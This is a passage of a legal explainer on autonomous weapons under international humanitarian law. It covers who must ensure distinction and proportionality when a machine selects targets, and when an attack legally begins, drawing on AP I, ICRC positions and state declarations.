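# Human control of autonomous weapons and responsibility for distinction and proportionality

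## What is an autonomous weapon, and what do distinction and proportionality ask of an attacker?

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human action. Examples range from simple landmines to drones that search an area for enemy radars. No treaty covers these weapons as a class, but international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, applies to them as it does to all conduct in armed conflict. Its most important rules here are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Both rules require judgement about a particular target at a particular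 time, but an autonomous weapon strikes targets that nobody has picked individually. Governments, lawyers and armed forces have argued for more than a decade about who must make that judgement and what control over the weapon that person needs.

### The rules on attacks

The main text is *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (AP I), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 49 defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so shooting down an incoming missile with a ship's gun legally counts as an attack.

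Article 48 contains the basic rule of distinction. The parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Under Article 51, civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets both conditions almost anywhere, but a hotel that meets them while troops are sleeping in it may stop meeting them when the troops leave. Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that the user cannot direct at a specific military objective or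 whose effects the user cannot limit as the treaty requires. Article 41 protects some combatants too, by banning attacks on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

An attack on a lawful target can comply with distinction and still kill civilians nearby. Article 51(5)(b) limits this harm by banning an attack that the attacker may expect to cause civilian death, injury or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". If a missile launcher that is a lawful target stands beside an apartment block, the commander must estimate how many people are at home at that hour and weigh the expected harm against the military value of destroying the launcher that day. The two have no common unit, and the treaty gives no ratio for comparing them. Lawfulness also depends on what was foreseeable before the attack, so a reckless strike can be unlawful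 even if it kills no one, while civilian harm that nobody could have foreseen does not by itself make a careful strike unlawful.

Article 57 sets out the precautions that these rules require in an attack. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and refrain from launching an attack likely to be disproportionate. An attack must be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Attackers must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit, and where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. "Feasible" means practically possible at the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military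 considerations.

Several military powers never joined the treaty. According to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025, but the United States, Iran and Pakistan had signed without ratifying, and Israel, India and Turkey had not signed. The core rules still bind these states as customary law. Els Debuf, who headed work on customary law at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explained in remarks that the Charity & Security Network published that a practice binds even states that never formally agreed to it if it is widespread, representative and virtually uniform, and states accept it as law. *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, a chapter of the ICRC's study of customary law by Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005), concludes that proportionality binds all parties on this basis, both in wars between states and in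 civil wars. The chapter also records that France voted against Article 51 at the drafting conference because it thought the paragraph containing the proportionality rule was too complex for a state defending itself against invasion, though France entered no reservation to the article when it later ratified.

The proportionality rule is agreed, but its details are open to dispute, most relevantly here whether military advantage should be assessed for each strike or for the attack as a whole. Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, have declared that it means the advantage of the whole attack rather than of isolated parts of it, and the US military's law of war manual takes the same position. In its March 2026 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, provided that the "whole" is a finite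 event with defined limits. If several autonomous munitions attack the radars of a single air-defence system, the user may weigh each strike in light of the larger operation. Strikes with no such connection must each be proportionate on their own. The test for cases of doubt is also not fully settled. AP I requires an attacker in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian and that a house or school is not in military use, while the ICRC describes the general test more loosely, as whether there are sufficient indicators to warrant an attack.

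### From activation to strike

The definition at the head of this section is close to the one in Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, which describes a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the American definitions depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets rather than on the machine's sophistication. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the "standard view" and report that the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and many scholars share it. States in the UN weapons talks settled on a similar characterisation in September 2026.

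The standard view is broad enough to include landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home on radar signals, and it does not require artificial intelligence. Some governments and critics have preferred a much narrower definition. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and then stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood object that such a definition sacrifices usefulness for a political aim, since it covers almost nothing that anyone can build. They are right about the practical effect, because the difficulty for distinction and proportionality arises as soon as a machine picks the target, whether or not it understands anything.

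An old example of such a weapon is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that has been able to find and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026). A crew launches it towards an area. This launch is the activation, after which the weapon needs no further human action. Its sensor picks up radio emissions, and software compares each one with a target profile, a stored description of the signals that enemy radars give off. When the two match, the drone flies into the source and explodes. Other weapons follow the same sequence but measure heat, shape, speed, weight or sound, and their profiles might describe the outline of a tank or the noise of a submarine.

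The person who launches an autonomous weapon chooses a type of target and an area, and what the weapon detects there determines the specific strike. According to the ICRC, users do not choose, and will probably not know, which person or object will trigger the strike, exactly when and where it will happen, or who else it will affect. In a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) attribute this to the human decision being made earlier than with other weapons, based on assumptions about what the circumstances will be when the weapon fires. Armed forces accept this because the weapon reacts faster than a person could and keeps working when the enemy jams the radio link.

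The gap in the user's knowledge can lead to two kinds of mistake. The machine may misread its surroundings because of a faulty sensor, bad weather or an enemy who feeds it false signals. It may also work perfectly and still carry out an unlawful strike, because a target profile describes physical traits, while the legality of a strike depends on the target's status. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon meant for civilian-type utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, which could also strike trucks of the same shape full of fleeing civilians. A sensor may not distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender from one about to shoulder it. Better engineering helps a great deal with misreadings but much less with status, which can change between activation and strike while the object's appearance stays the same. The risk is smaller for objects that are military by nature, such as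 naval submarines, whose sonar signature few merchant ships share.

### Drones with pilots, and software that only advises

Most military drones are not autonomous weapons. With a remotely piloted drone, a person watches a video feed, picks the target and fires. Software may steer the aircraft or keep the camera on a moving car, but the ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that a person has already chosen. For example, according to Just Security, operators of earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, a small drone that explodes on impact, flew it for nearly the whole mission. They gave up control only at the final dive, when the drone could keep pursuing the selected target even if the link failed.

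A decision-support system is software that analyzes images, intercepts or other data and proposes or ranks targets for a human, who then decides. It does not fire weapons, and the ICRC excludes it from its analysis of autonomous weapons. Although the legal distinction is clear enough, the two kinds of system often come up in the same debates because a person who quickly approves a long list of proposed targets may know little more about each one than a crew launching a Harpy knows about its target.

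The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is less clear. The Pentagon's directive defines semi-autonomous weapons as those that strike only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected, and it gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones now search the area for single tanks, it is hard to maintain that a human selected them. The directive does not specify how narrowly the operator must define the group. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, so the Pentagon may have closed this gap since.

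### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military technology often sort these arrangements by the human's place in a "loop" of detecting, deciding and firing. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon cannot strike until a person selects or approves the target. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can strike by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of* the loop, nobody supervises the weapon after activation. Just Security matches "in" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on" to its operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

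These descriptions are handy, but Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (October 2026) notes that they have no agreed legal status. Before the directive's 2023 revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy, although many people believed the policy required one. The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which US diplomats described in 2016 as deliberately flexible.

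The same weapon can also be given different labels without any change to its hardware. The US firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on every engagement, which describes an operator "in the loop". AP I places its duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, whether they are in, on or out of the loop. An operator in the loop who approves a strike after looking at a blurred image for two seconds has verified very little, while a commander who sends an unsupervised weapon against a warship in an empty stretch of sea may have done everything that Article 57 requires.

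### Where armed forces use them now

According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against things that are military by nature, such as incoming missiles, military radars and warships, and mostly where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons are fixed in one place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. The familiar examples are defensive, such as rapid-fire guns that protect ships against missiles and systems on armoured vehicles that shoot down approaching rockets. The main exception is mines, which armies have scattered with far fewer limits. The civilian toll led most states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

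The ICRC also sees these limits loosening. Armed forces are bringing AI into targeting, developing swarms, and widening both the types of target and the situations of use, notably with loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. The paper first appeared in October 2025, and by November 2026 the ICRC was warning that the risks had intensified throughout the year, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. By then, investigators had also described a Russian drone in Ukraine that apparently picked its own target at a petrol station. The ICRC's account of use as still limited calls for some caution, because it gives no counts and relies on a 2015 working paper for supervised defensive systems. The ICRC also supports its proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people by claiming that armed forces do not yet use them that way. Public information often does not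 show how much a human was involved in a given strike, so nobody outside the armed forces can say with confidence how far practice has already changed.

### Duty, attribution and liability

Much confusion in this field comes from the word "responsible". Calling an operator responsible for a strike can mean that the operator had to make it lawful, that the strike legally counts as the operator's act, or that the operator should go to prison for it. Different bodies of law govern these questions, and an operator can be responsible in one sense but not in another.

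Suppose an army unit activates an autonomous weapon against enemy trucks, and the weapon destroys a bus full of civilians. The duty to make the attack lawful, called the compliance duty, comes from the rules set out above. It existed before the launch and would have existed even if the weapon had hit nothing. It covers what someone should have checked, limited or called off.

Attribution determines whose act the strike was. States are abstract entities that act through people, as Boulanin and colleagues put it, and the law of state responsibility treats the conduct of a state's soldiers, and of groups acting on its instructions or under its direction or control, as the state's own. The destruction of the bus is therefore an act of the state whose soldiers launched the weapon, even if no single soldier did anything blameworthy.

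Liability concerns the consequences of an act and requires more than attribution. The state owes reparation only if the act also broke one of its obligations and no recognised excuse applies. A person is guilty of a war crime only if the conduct was a serious violation and that person had the required state of mind. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, this generally means intent and knowledge. If the unit skimped on its checks but nobody intended civilian deaths or knew they would occur, the state may owe compensation even though no one is guilty of a crime. If the unit did everything feasible and the fault was undetectable, there may be no violation at all.

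Boulanin and colleagues show why we cannot infer that a human owed the duty just because no court can convict a machine. The Rome Statute applies only to natural persons, but the treaties on the conduct of hostilities are less explicit about who, or what, may carry out the steps they require.

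## Who owes these duties when a machine selects the target?

Additional Protocol I places its duties on states and people, not on machines. The operator already has these duties, so they do not shift from the machine to the operator when the machine picks the target. An autonomous weapon does change who has to do the work of complying and how much each person can know about the strike. Lawyers disagree about how far that change goes.

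### Whom the rules address

Article 48 requires "the Parties to the conflict" to distinguish between civilians and combatants, so the basic duty of distinction falls on a state or armed group as a whole. Article 57(2)(a) places the duties to verify targets, choose suitable weapons and refrain from disproportionate attacks on a smaller group, "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Other provisions do not specify who is bound. Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and Article 57(2)(b) provides that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" when it turns out to be unlawful. The customary version of the latter rule, as Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck record it, requires each party to the conflict to cancel or suspend such an attack.

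The rules on distinction and proportionality do not mention machines. The ICRC rejects reading them as allowing a machine to bear these duties, because states and armed groups can only act through human beings. It concludes that human commanders and combatants must fulfil the obligations on the conduct of hostilities, and that a human always decides to launch a weapon and carry out the attack, even when people describe the weapon as making a "decision".

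A gap remains lower down the chain of command. A sergeant who launches a weapon on a colonel's orders has arguably neither planned the attack nor decided upon it. If Article 57(2)(a) does not cover the sergeant, the person closest to the weapon may owe fewer duties than those higher up the chain. Gaudreau (2003), in *The reservations to the Protocols additional to the Geneva Conventions*, reports that delegates at the drafting conference of 1974–1977 were already sharply divided about military commanders' responsibilities. Some considered the wording of Article 57 too imprecise for a rule whose breach could lead to prosecution.

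### Rank and knowledge

When Switzerland ratified the treaty, it tried to limit these duties by rank, declaring Article 57(2) "binding only on battalion or group commanders and higher echelons". It feared the article would burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to senior ones. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, so the reservation would have exempted almost everyone who personally launches a drone. Gaudreau worried that it considerably narrowed the range of people the article was meant to bind. She cites the ICRC's commentary on the treaty, which reports that a very large majority of delegations wanted a single provision for all situations, including close combat, where even low-ranking officers must make grave decisions about civilians. The commentary concludes that an army's high command must train its people well enough to act correctly.

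Switzerland withdrew its reservations on 17 June 2005. The World Intellectual Property Organization's copy of the treaty's declarations, which is not the official register, no longer lists a reservation on Article 57. Gaudreau found no other state that had limited the article by rank, so a lieutenant or sergeant who plans or decides upon an attack cannot avoid the article's duties by saying that a superior was responsible.

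Twelve other states made declarations about knowledge, and these matter more for autonomous weapons. Britain's declaration, which WIPO still lists, provides that commanders "and others responsible for planning, deciding upon, or executing attacks" must reach decisions on their assessment of the information "reasonably available to them at the relevant time". This protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but it also treats people who merely execute attacks as having decisions to make. Australia, the Netherlands and New Zealand also included those who execute attacks.

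The declarations differ in how much effort they expect of commanders. Austria's counts only the information "actually available" to the commander, while Belgium's also counts information the commander could feasibly have obtained. Suppose a commander launches a radar-homing weapon without asking whether the nearby airport emits similar signals. Under the Austrian wording, the commander might plead ignorance if the answer was in a technical manual that nobody had brought to headquarters. The Belgian wording makes that plea much harder, and so does the British, because a commander can reasonably be expected to find out what the weapon reacts to. The stricter reading fits better with the duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target, which would mean little if attackers could reduce it by not asking.

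### A weapon owes nothing

The simplest answer is that the weapon's users owe these duties, as they always have, because the weapon is a tool. The US military takes this position in its Law of War Manual, which the US Department of Defense describes as authoritative legal guidance for its personnel. According to the Manual's section on autonomy in weapons, the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons, and an object could not assume an obligation in any case. A weapon may be able to determine facts, such as whether a signal matches a stored pattern, but the law does not require it to make legal determinations. The Manual adds that users may have to take more precautions when a weapon's autonomy is more sophisticated, such as monitoring it or having it switch itself off after a set time.

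The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons also places duties on its own staff. According to the extracts in Danzin's *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, those who authorise the use of such weapons, direct their use or operate them must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. This list is broader than the one in Article 57(2)(a) because it expressly includes operators.

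The best argument for this view is that it always leaves someone responsible. If a machine could owe the duty, a commander could discharge it by handing over the task, and the civilians at risk would depend on the obligations of a machine that cannot understand rules or be punished. The ICRC concludes from this that a built-in safety feature, such as a self-deactivation mechanism, does not in itself satisfy the duty to take precautions, and that an attacker cannot excuse omitting a feasible precaution by saying that the chosen weapon made it impossible. If an autonomous weapon strikes too fast for anyone to intervene, and a slower weapon would let a person stop the strike and spare civilians, the law may require the slower one.

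Critics of the "tool" answer can accept this reasoning and still find it incomplete. A rifle does nothing until a soldier fires it, and that soldier owes duties too. When an infantry company attacks a trench, the commander judges the attack as a whole, but each soldier must also hold fire if an enemy in front of them raises both hands. If autonomous drones attack the same trench, the commander's duty is the same, but no soldiers are there to make those last checks, and the drones owe no duties. The law has not moved any duty to the commander, so "nothing shifts" is correct about who can hold a duty. But the phrase is misleading about how demanding the duty becomes, because the commander must now anticipate situations that soldiers would have handled on the spot.

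### From the person who fires to the person who activates

Another answer is that the duty moves from the person who would have fired to the person who activates the weapon. Activation is the last human act before the strike, so any human judgement about the attack must be made by then. (The next section discusses how early that judgement can be made.) The ICRC supports a version of this answer by treating each engagement as an attack that begins at activation, which makes the user answerable for every strike that may follow. The law on landmines offers a precedent, because the ICRC notes that several rules normally tied to attacks apply from the moment a person lays the mine.

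Assigning these duties to the person who activates the weapon works well when that person also chooses the area and the weapon. A special forces team leader who sends a loitering munition over a hill to look for armoured vehicles has both planned and decided upon the attack. The rule works less well for larger units. On a warship, the captain may order the crew to put a defensive gun into automatic mode, and a junior sailor then turns the switch. But it is the captain who knows which aircraft are expected and has decided that the threat justifies automatic fire. If the whole duty fell on whoever turns the switch, it would fall on the person with the least information and authority, and armed forces could protect senior officers by having someone else turn it.

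Article 57 is a better guide because it places duties on those who plan or decide on an attack. Activating the weapon can be strong evidence that a person decided on the attack, but a person who is only carrying out someone else's decision has not made one. The Pentagon's directive requires an autonomous weapon to stop or obtain additional operator input if it cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area. An operator who then tells it to continue has made a new choice about an attack that the commander's original limits did not cover, and has a much weaker claim to have merely followed instructions.

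### Designers and programmers

A third group, the weapon's developers, has usually finished its work long before the attack. Tim McFarland, an Australian legal scholar, argues in *Factors Shaping the Legal Implications of Increasingly Autonomous Military Systems* (2015) that an autonomous weapon carries out instructions that people wrote earlier rather than making free choices, so greater autonomy transfers some control over its behaviour from operators in the field to those who develop and configure it. Boulanin and colleagues also observe that the engineers and technicians who develop an autonomous weapon help to determine the effects of an attack, as do the commanders and operators who later use it.

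The argument that developers share these duties is strongest when a technical choice determines who may be hit. Software that compares a vehicle with a target profile needs a threshold for how similar the two must be to count as a match. A low threshold helps the weapon find more enemy vehicles under camouflage nets but also makes it strike more civilian trucks. If a developer fixes the threshold and the commander can neither see nor change it, the developer has made part of the trade-off between military success and civilian safety. Holding only the commander to the duty of distinction would then ignore the person who had the most influence over mistaken strikes on civilian trucks.

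The usual reply is that developers do not know the facts about an attack that a proportionality judgement requires. They cannot tell which village the weapon will fly over, whether its inhabitants have fled, or what destroying a particular launcher would be worth to a commander two years later. It is also hard to describe a civilian software engineer working for a manufacturer in peacetime as someone who plans "an attack", because no attack yet exists. The reply is convincing insofar as judging an attack requires facts about it.

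States and officials also owe duties before a weapon reaches its user. Article 36 of AP I requires states to determine, when they develop or acquire a weapon, whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. According to the ICRC, the reviewers must be able to understand and predict how an autonomous weapon functions, and must review it again if software changes alter how it selects or engages targets. Under the American directive, three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Before development, they must verify, among other things, that the design and intended use account for risks to people and objects other than the target. These are duties to provide a weapon that people can use lawfully, and the user must still use it lawfully.

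The harder cases involve work done between a weapon's manufacture and its launch. A military technician who loads radar signatures for tonight's mission, knowing the area and the enemy units there, is helping to plan that mission, whatever their job title. The same can be true of a contractor who sends a unit new target profiles every week based on footage from its last battles. The useful test is how much the person knows about a specific operation and how far their choices determine it. As armed forces update software faster during a war, more programmers will probably meet this test than when weapons ran only on code that was years old.

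### Software that carries out part of the rule

Even if only people can owe a duty, they may be able to use a machine to perform it. The best-known design for this is the "ethical governor", which the American roboticist Ronald Arkin developed in work published from 2007 onwards. One part of the robot's software proposes to fire, and the governor checks the proposal against stored constraints drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies, for example because the target is inside a cemetery, or if no mission instruction calls for the attack. Otherwise, it estimates the damage from the available weapons and aiming points and searches for an option that keeps civilian harm within the limit for a target of that military importance. If it finds none, the robot does not fire. Arkin also included a component that requires a human operator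 to explicitly accept responsibility before the mission.

Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, made the legal case for such a division in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014). He argued that IHL addresses only human beings, including those who design, program and use a weapon, but that they may still let a machine sort targets if it does so at least as well as a person. He noted that a machine feels no fear and has no life to protect, so it can wait longer before firing. Sassòli was more doubtful about proportionality, because the value of a target changes as operations proceed, and a weapon could account for this only if its users constantly updated it on their plans.

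Both proposals leave an important judgement with people. Arkin's governor can compare expected damage with a limit, but a person must first set that limit by deciding how much civilian harm a given type of target justifies, which is the contested part of proportionality. The limit may also become wrong within days, for example if a ceasefire is near and the target has lost most of its value.

States disagree about how much of the rule a machine may carry out. Boulanin and colleagues found three positions in the UN talks:

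- IHL requires humans themselves to make the decisions and judgements its rules call for. This is a claim about how an attack comes about as well as about its results.
- What matters is to avoid unlawful effects, so in theory machine processes could supply at least some of the agency needed to apply the rules. The report cites Israeli, Russian and American submissions in this connection.
- Humans alone are responsible, but they may rely on machines, and perhaps should, when this is likely to reduce unlawful harm. The report cites Germany, Australia and Britain here.

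The United States appears as an example of the most permissive position, although its own Manual states that only persons have obligations. These positions are compatible because a state can hold only people responsible for an attack while allowing machines to perform some of its steps. The UN expert group agreed in 2019 that accountability cannot pass to machines, but Boulanin and colleagues note that this leaves open how far humans may rely on machines to fulfil their legal duties.

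The ICRC allows machines to carry out "certain technical tasks" but requires humans to decide whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective. For incoming missiles, this differs little from Sassòli's view. A ship's crew can decide in advance that any object approaching at several times the speed of sound, on a collision course and far from civilian air routes, is a military objective. The gun's radar then only measures speed and direction. No such measurement can establish whether a person carrying a rifle is a lawful target. How much software can do therefore depends less on the general principle than on whether a human can express the legal test as physical facts that will still be true at the time of the strike.

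Relying on software also differs from relying on a subordinate, even if the two are equally accurate. A commander may trust a scout's report partly because the scout is also under a duty to tell soldiers from civilians and can be punished for inventing an answer. Software gives no such assurance, so the commander must rely on tests, known error rates and limits on where the weapon goes. Better instruments also raise the standard that an attacker must meet. *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, points out that the meaning of "feasible" has kept pace with new ways of gathering and combining information. An attacker with software that could detect civilians near a target would find it hard to justify switching it off.

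### What a junior operator owes

A junior operator may have chosen neither the target nor the weapon and may know little about the purpose of the attack. The operator usually cannot see the intelligence the commander relied on and has no way to judge how much destroying a command post would help the campaign. It would therefore be unreasonable to expect the operator to make a full proportionality assessment, but the operator still has several duties.

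The operator's most ordinary duty is to perform the checks that belong to the role. Before launch, the operator can confirm that the weapon has the right target profile and that the area and time limits match the order, and can check for warnings of sensor failure. These checks are part of how the armed forces as a whole do "everything feasible". If the order covers a valley to the north but the operator enters the coordinates of a town to the south, the commander's assessment no longer applies to the attack that takes place.

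An operator must also report doubts, and this is probably the most important duty in practice. The operator may be the first or only person to see that refugees are moving through the area or that the weapon keeps marking farm vehicles as possible targets. Article 57(2)(b) requires suspension when unlawfulness "becomes apparent", and not only when it becomes apparent to a senior officer. An operator who has the means and authority to stop the weapon must then do so, and one who doesn't must immediately tell someone who does. Article 87 of AP I gives commanders matching duties to make sure that those under their command know their obligations and to act against breaches. A unit that punishes operators for interrupting attacks undermines a precaution the law expects it to take.

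Finally, the operator must refuse a manifestly unlawful order. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck list this as a customary rule that binds every combatant. An order is manifestly unlawful only if its illegality is obvious. The classic description comes from an Israeli military court, which wrote after border police killed villagers at Kafr Qasim in 1956 that such an order has a black flag flying over it. An order to release drones that attack any moving person over a crowded market would be manifestly unlawful. An order to search countryside for military radars would not be, even if the commander had badly underestimated the number of families living there.

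Refusal is therefore a weak safeguard against the mistakes that autonomous weapons are most likely to cause. Orders to activate them tend to describe a type of target and a box on a map, and both can look perfectly proper to someone who does not know what else is in the box. A rule that asks junior staff to disobey only in obvious cases will catch massacres, but it will miss most faulty target profiles and most outdated population estimates. For those, the law depends on operators who ask questions and on superiors who answer them. (Whether an operator who obeyed can be convicted is a question of criminal law, which a later section covers.)

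### How one attack divides the duties

Suppose a brigade wants to destroy the mobile radars of an enemy air-defence unit in a valley that also contains a village and a small civilian airport. It plans to release six loitering munitions that home on radar signals. Four people are directly involved, and each can make the attack unlawful in a different way.

| Person | Main tasks | A typical failure |
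|---|---|---|
| Planner | Verify that military radars are in the valley, check what else emits similar signals, estimate how many civilians are near likely targets, and propose limits on area and time | Leaving the airport's weather radar out of the analysis |
| Commander | Decide whether to attack, consider less harmful weapons, weigh civilian harm against military advantage, set the limits and keep a way to call the attack off | Doubling the search area without asking for a new estimate |
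| Legal adviser | Test the plan against the rules and point out missing information | Approving the target type without asking how the weapon recognises it |
| Operator | Enter and check the ordered limits, watch for changes, report doubts and stop the weapon where possible | Launching although the display shows a different target profile |

Article 82 of AP I requires states to have legal advisers available to military commanders when necessary, but the commander makes the decision. A lawyer who finds an attack lawful does not become the person who decided on it, and the commander must still judge proportionality. An adviser who conceals a known problem is in a different position, because the commander then decides on false information that the adviser supplied.

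Lawyers disagree about whether one of the four should hold the duty for the whole attack. Boulanin and colleagues describe one school that assigns it to a single person, normally the commander, who is best placed to make context-dependent assessments and remains the ultimate decision maker even when others do parts of the work. The other school spreads the duty across everyone who contributes to targeting. Critics reply that this leaves no one fully responsible. Defenders answer that modern attacks already involve many people, and that sharing the duty is acceptable as long as the chain of command makes clear who decides what and each decision can be traced afterwards.

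The plural in "those who plan or decide" favours the second school. The critics' worry holds only if sharing a duty means dividing it, and the treaty does not support that reading. In the valley, the planner has a duty to check the radar signals properly and the commander has a duty to decide properly, and neither duty reduces the other. The commander may rely on the planner's work where that is reasonable. If the planner assured the commander that the airport's radar was outside the target profile, and nothing suggested otherwise, the main failure is the planner's, but if the commander never asked, both have failed.

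The four roles also assume that a person starts the process, which may change. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The Pentagon maintains that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. If such a system did start an attack, the monitor would have a duty to stop it once a problem became apparent, but would not have planned or decided on it. Those who authorised the system to act in that area against that type of target would have decided on the attack, and they would have needed to verify and weigh the possible strikes when they gave the authorisation. If they had not, no one would have made the required assessment,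 and the attack would breach Article 57 even if the monitor had done nothing wrong.

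## When must the human judge the attack, if the machine strikes later?

Distinction and proportionality apply to an "attack", so when someone must make these judgements depends on when an attack begins and how much it includes. A soldier with a rifle decides, fires and hits within seconds, so lawyers seldom need to separate these steps. A loitering munition may search for hours between activation and strike, and a weapon that carries several rounds may hit several targets on one mission. Article 49 of AP I defines an attack as an act of violence but does not specify when it begins or ends.

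### What counts as one attack

Boulanin and colleagues describe two ways to decide when an attack begins. Lawyers can look for the moment when a person or object comes into direct danger, but that moment is disputable. It could be when the weapon selects its target, or as early as activation, when everything in the search area becomes a possible match. Lawyers can also look for the human act that triggers the violence. A 1996 protocol on landmines seems to take this approach, because it prohibits the indiscriminate "placement" of mines, however long afterwards someone steps on one. For an autonomous weapon, the closest equivalent to placing a mine is activation, except perhaps when a crew switches the weapon on at base and it starts searching only on arrival. The United States argued more cautiously in a 2019 working paper that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack.

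The size of an attack is just as uncertain. The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024) gives an example from its researcher Jonathan Kwik. At noon, a commander activates an autonomous weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock, the commander uses it again, and it fires six shots at four tanks guarding a city's main routes. There are thirteen attacks if each shot is an attack, eight if each target is, and two if each activation is. Kwik groups strikes that are close together in time and space and counts five, presumably one for the platoon and one for each tank on a separate road.

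The number of attacks matters because each one needs its own legal assessment. If each shot were an attack, a person might have to make a judgement between shots, which could rule out autonomous weapons entirely. If each activation were a single attack, one judgement could cover a whole day of strikes, and the commander could weigh civilian deaths at a minor target in the evening against the value of destroying a headquarters that morning.

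Article 51(5)(a) of AP I already limits the broader reading by prohibiting bombardments that treat clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective. It is less clear whether this rule also prevents a user from programming one weapon to strike several separate targets on a single mission, and Boulanin and colleagues leave the point open. SIPRI (2023) notes that states still need to clarify what a "specific military objective" means for weapons that work from preprogrammed profiles.

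### The ICRC's standard: every possible strike

The ICRC counts a separate attack each time the weapon selects and engages a particular person or object, even if the weapon fires several rounds at once. Each attack begins at activation. On this view, Kwik's commander launched eight attacks, four beginning at noon and four at three o'clock.

The view that an attack begins when the weapon is activated rests on the ICRC's position that only humans can decide whether an attack is lawful, and that activation is their last chance to do so. The ICRC also cites the landmine protocol's rules on placement as support.

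The user must therefore assess every strike that could happen in the search area while the weapon is active, whoever or whatever triggers it. The user must also allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike. For example, someone who sends a weapon after a certain type of troop carrier needs to know what other vehicles use the same roads. The ICRC considers the attack indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. It also considers the attack indiscriminate if the user doesn't know what else might trigger strikes, which it compares to firing blind.

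Meeting this standard requires some technical knowledge. The user has to understand what the sensors measure, how darkness or bad weather affects them and how the enemy might deceive them. The ICRC points out that users of ordinary guided bombs already need such knowledge, since a satellite-guided bomb may miss if the enemy interferes with the signal. The number of possible strikes also grows with the size of the area, the length of the search and the variety of targets, so nobody can assess them all unless the user keeps these within strict limits. (The ICRC wants a treaty to require such limits, a proposal that a later section covers.)

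The comparison with mines helps to show when the duty arises, but also how badly an advance judgement can fail. A minefield that threatened only soldiers when an army laid it may lie under a farmer's field ten years later. A loitering munition that searches for an hour leaves much less time for such changes. But it moves around to find targets, while a mine stays in one place, where soldiers can fence it off.

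### Reasonable anticipation

Critics of the ICRC's standard argue that the law requires reasonable foresight, and that nobody can guarantee the legality of every possible strike. Singapore argued this at the September 2026 session of the Group of Governmental Experts, the UN forum on these weapons. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore wanted the draft text to keep the word "anticipated" before "effects", because the legal standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction". An earlier draft, the group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), similarly called for effects that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control.

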